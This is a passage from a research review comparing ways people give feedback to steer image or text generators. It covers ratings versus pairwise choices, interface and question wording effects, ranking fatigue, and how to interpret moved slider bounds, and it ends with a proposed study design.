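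The format in which people judged responses also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and one on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then compared these picks with a reference model's responses. When they judged by choosing, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When they judged by rating, the ratings-trained model was slightly ahead. The trial proposed earlier would have people judge their final pictures in pairs, which might favour systems that learn from choices. Also asking for a separate rating of each picture would guard against this.

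In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement between ratings and choices when the same annotators gave both. Three to five people per task scored two responses on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. When the helpfulness scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so choices can separate outputs that a coarse scale leaves tied.

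The correlation probably overstates how compatible the two formats are. People chose between responses they had just scored, so they could make the choice fit the scores. The researchers also calculated the correlation from averages of the three most similar answers to each task, after dropping the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. Agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.878 after the researchers discarded outlying answers and pairs with no overall winner.

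On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two responses, the best ratings-based reward model scored 93.0 and the best preference-based model trained from scratch scored 92.7. With this much filtered data, the answer format made little difference, but a person steering towards one picture has no other annotators to average out their mistakes.

### Changing the question or the display

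Even within pairwise choice, the interface can change what people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the formula a system would use to interpret them. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then chose between two short paths at a time.

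A person can judge such a path by the points it collects or by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available. A path that picks up coins may collect more points than one that heads for the goal, even though heading for the goal is better play. The researchers tried three ways to influence which standard people used.

| Change | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
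| Show each path's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Closer to the displayed standard in both cases (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Closer to the taught standard in both cases (p < 0.01) |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift towards points (p < 0.05), no clear shift towards regret |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards points. In a version of the game with random events, a new wording meant to promote a third standard moved people significantly towards regret instead, so a designer can't assume that a wording will have its intended effect.

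In the first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues never told people to use the displayed numbers, but people's choices moved towards them anyway. Participants in the magazine study also saw scores, displayed under the covers, which may likewise have drawn their choices and rankings towards the formula that the researchers used to measure success.

Teaching people to choose by a formula doesn't always help the system learn, either. People who were taught to count points did choose by points, but a system trained on their answers found near-optimal behaviour less often than one trained on untaught people's answers. The researchers think that choices based on points were consistent with several possible goals. In personal steering, teaching people a formula may also replace their own standard with one that is easier to model.

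Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, changed the display to make hard comparisons easier. Their interface breaks two long responses into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar claims. In their study, 160 people each judged five pairs with this interface and five with plain text, in a balanced order. Their choices matched existing labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with plain text (p = 0.029). Among the 138 people who were sometimes unsure, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

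Other people supplied the labels, so this "accuracy" measures agreement with them, not how well participants expressed their own preferences. The interface also added 18 seconds per comparison. At that rate, participants spent more than six extra minutes for each additional answer that matched the labels. Shi and colleagues say the method suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone or style, so it is poorly suited to comparing most pictures.

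### Rankings, order and fatigue

In these studies, people scored outputs or chose between two. Bansal and colleagues call their choices "rankings", but their workers never ordered more than two responses at a time. The findings therefore apply directly to pairwise choice and only indirectly to full rankings, partial rankings and bounds.

*Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) examines longer rankings, in which people ordered types of sushi by taste, sliding puzzles by how close they were to being solved, and pictures of dots by the number of dots. The puzzles and dots have correct orders, so mistakes in ranking them can't be differences in taste. The paper calls human rankings "fickle" and argues that the Plackett-Luce model can't fully capture how they vary between people. This supports the critics' general worry, but it doesn't establish that people become careless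 in the middle of a ranking.

That claim is hard to test by asking people to repeat their rankings. In the earlier example of nine pictures, a person who followed the model would order the top two the same way twice about 54% of the time, and two middle neighbours about 51% of the time. Detecting so small a difference would take roughly 5,400 repeats of each kind. Comparing formats is a better test. The realist should put D above E in 62% of rankings and pick D equally often in a direct choice. If they order the last two pictures carelessly, D would come above E in only half of the rankings. About 250 independent answers in each format would be enough to detect this difference.

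Evidence on whether presentation order affects people's choices is mixed and comes from pairs. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The later response may have made a stronger impression, or better models may have written more of the second responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read two responses, found no significant preference for either position, but it found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice. A steering system could treat going back and forth as a sign that two outputs are nearly equal. A screen of nine pictures has more positions that could affect the choice, so the system should shuffle the pictures.

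The clearest hint about fatigue comes from the delivery game, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a standard and then moved them to a new game with different rules. People who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to calculate regret showed no shift towards using it. The regret group also reported significantly more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that the training had worn them out. This suggests that a demanding way of answering can fail after it has seemed to work in practice. Sliders with several attributes and long rankings might cause the same problem, but the experiment tested neither.

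### When a bound moves

A person who raises the minimum realism to 0.70 and later lowers it to 0.50 may have placed the slider badly, changed their mind, or learned what the system can make. The reason is just as unclear when someone changes their answer to a repeated choice, but a slider makes the change easy to see.

If the move is noise, Active-MoSH's averaging is the right response, and the second setting would lower the estimate from 0.66 to 0.59. If the person has changed their mind, a system can give the new setting more weight by adding uncertainty to its estimate before each update. For example, raising the variance from 0.008 to 0.048 would bring the new estimate to 0.53.

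The system should update differently when a person changes a bound after learning what is achievable. Suppose the person sets hard minimums of 0.70 on realism and 0.60 on vividness. None of the five pictures meets both, so they lower the vividness minimum to 0.40, which admits picture B, whose vividness is 0.45. A system that averaged the two settings would put the minimum at 0.50 and exclude B again. The person may still want a vividness of 0.60, so the system should keep that figure as a soft bound and use 0.40 as the hard one.

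What happened before a person moved a bound can help the system tell learning from noise. The person is more likely to be learning if the previous bounds left nothing to show, or if they had just seen an attractive picture outside those bounds. Moving the slider back and forth while the same pictures are on the screen looks more like noise. The clinicians in Chen and colleagues' account of treatment planning were learning.

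In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.68) than either annotator's new scores did with their own first scores. Random slips alone wouldn't normally produce that pattern, so the annotators may have come to understand the scale in a similar way. But the set included texts on which annotators had first differed by more than 50 points, and some of those scores would have moved closer together by chance.

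The magazine study measured how fast people reached good pictures, so it doesn't show whether people later stand by the limits they set. C-MoSH shows people outputs just outside their limits, and could provide some evidence if it recorded how often they accept them. Frequent acceptance would mean that people treat their hard bounds as soft ones.

### A study that would separate these explanations

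Researchers should have the same people judge the same fixed sets of pictures in every format, twice, a few days apart. The sets need to be fixed because if a steering system chose new pictures after each answer, people would see different pictures in each format. The researchers would shuffle the order of the formats and pictures, hide earlier answers, and use ordinary personal goals as well as written briefs. They could then check whether, for example, a ranking and a choice agree less often than two rankings or two choices do. To measure fatigue, they would place some repeated sets early and late in each session.

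For bounds, everyone would set limits before seeing what the model can make. Half would then browse the available pictures, while the other half spent the same time on unrelated ones. Both groups would then set their limits again, with the sliders starting in random positions. The change in the second group's limits would measure noise, and any additional change in the first group's would measure learning. If both groups' limits changed by similar amounts, a system could reasonably average the old and new settings. If browsing made the limits change much more, the system should give the latest setting more weight.

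A few days later, participants would see pictures from just inside and just outside their final limits, without scores or labels, and say which they would accept. If they accepted many from outside the limits, a system should stop using those limits to discard outputs before participants see them.
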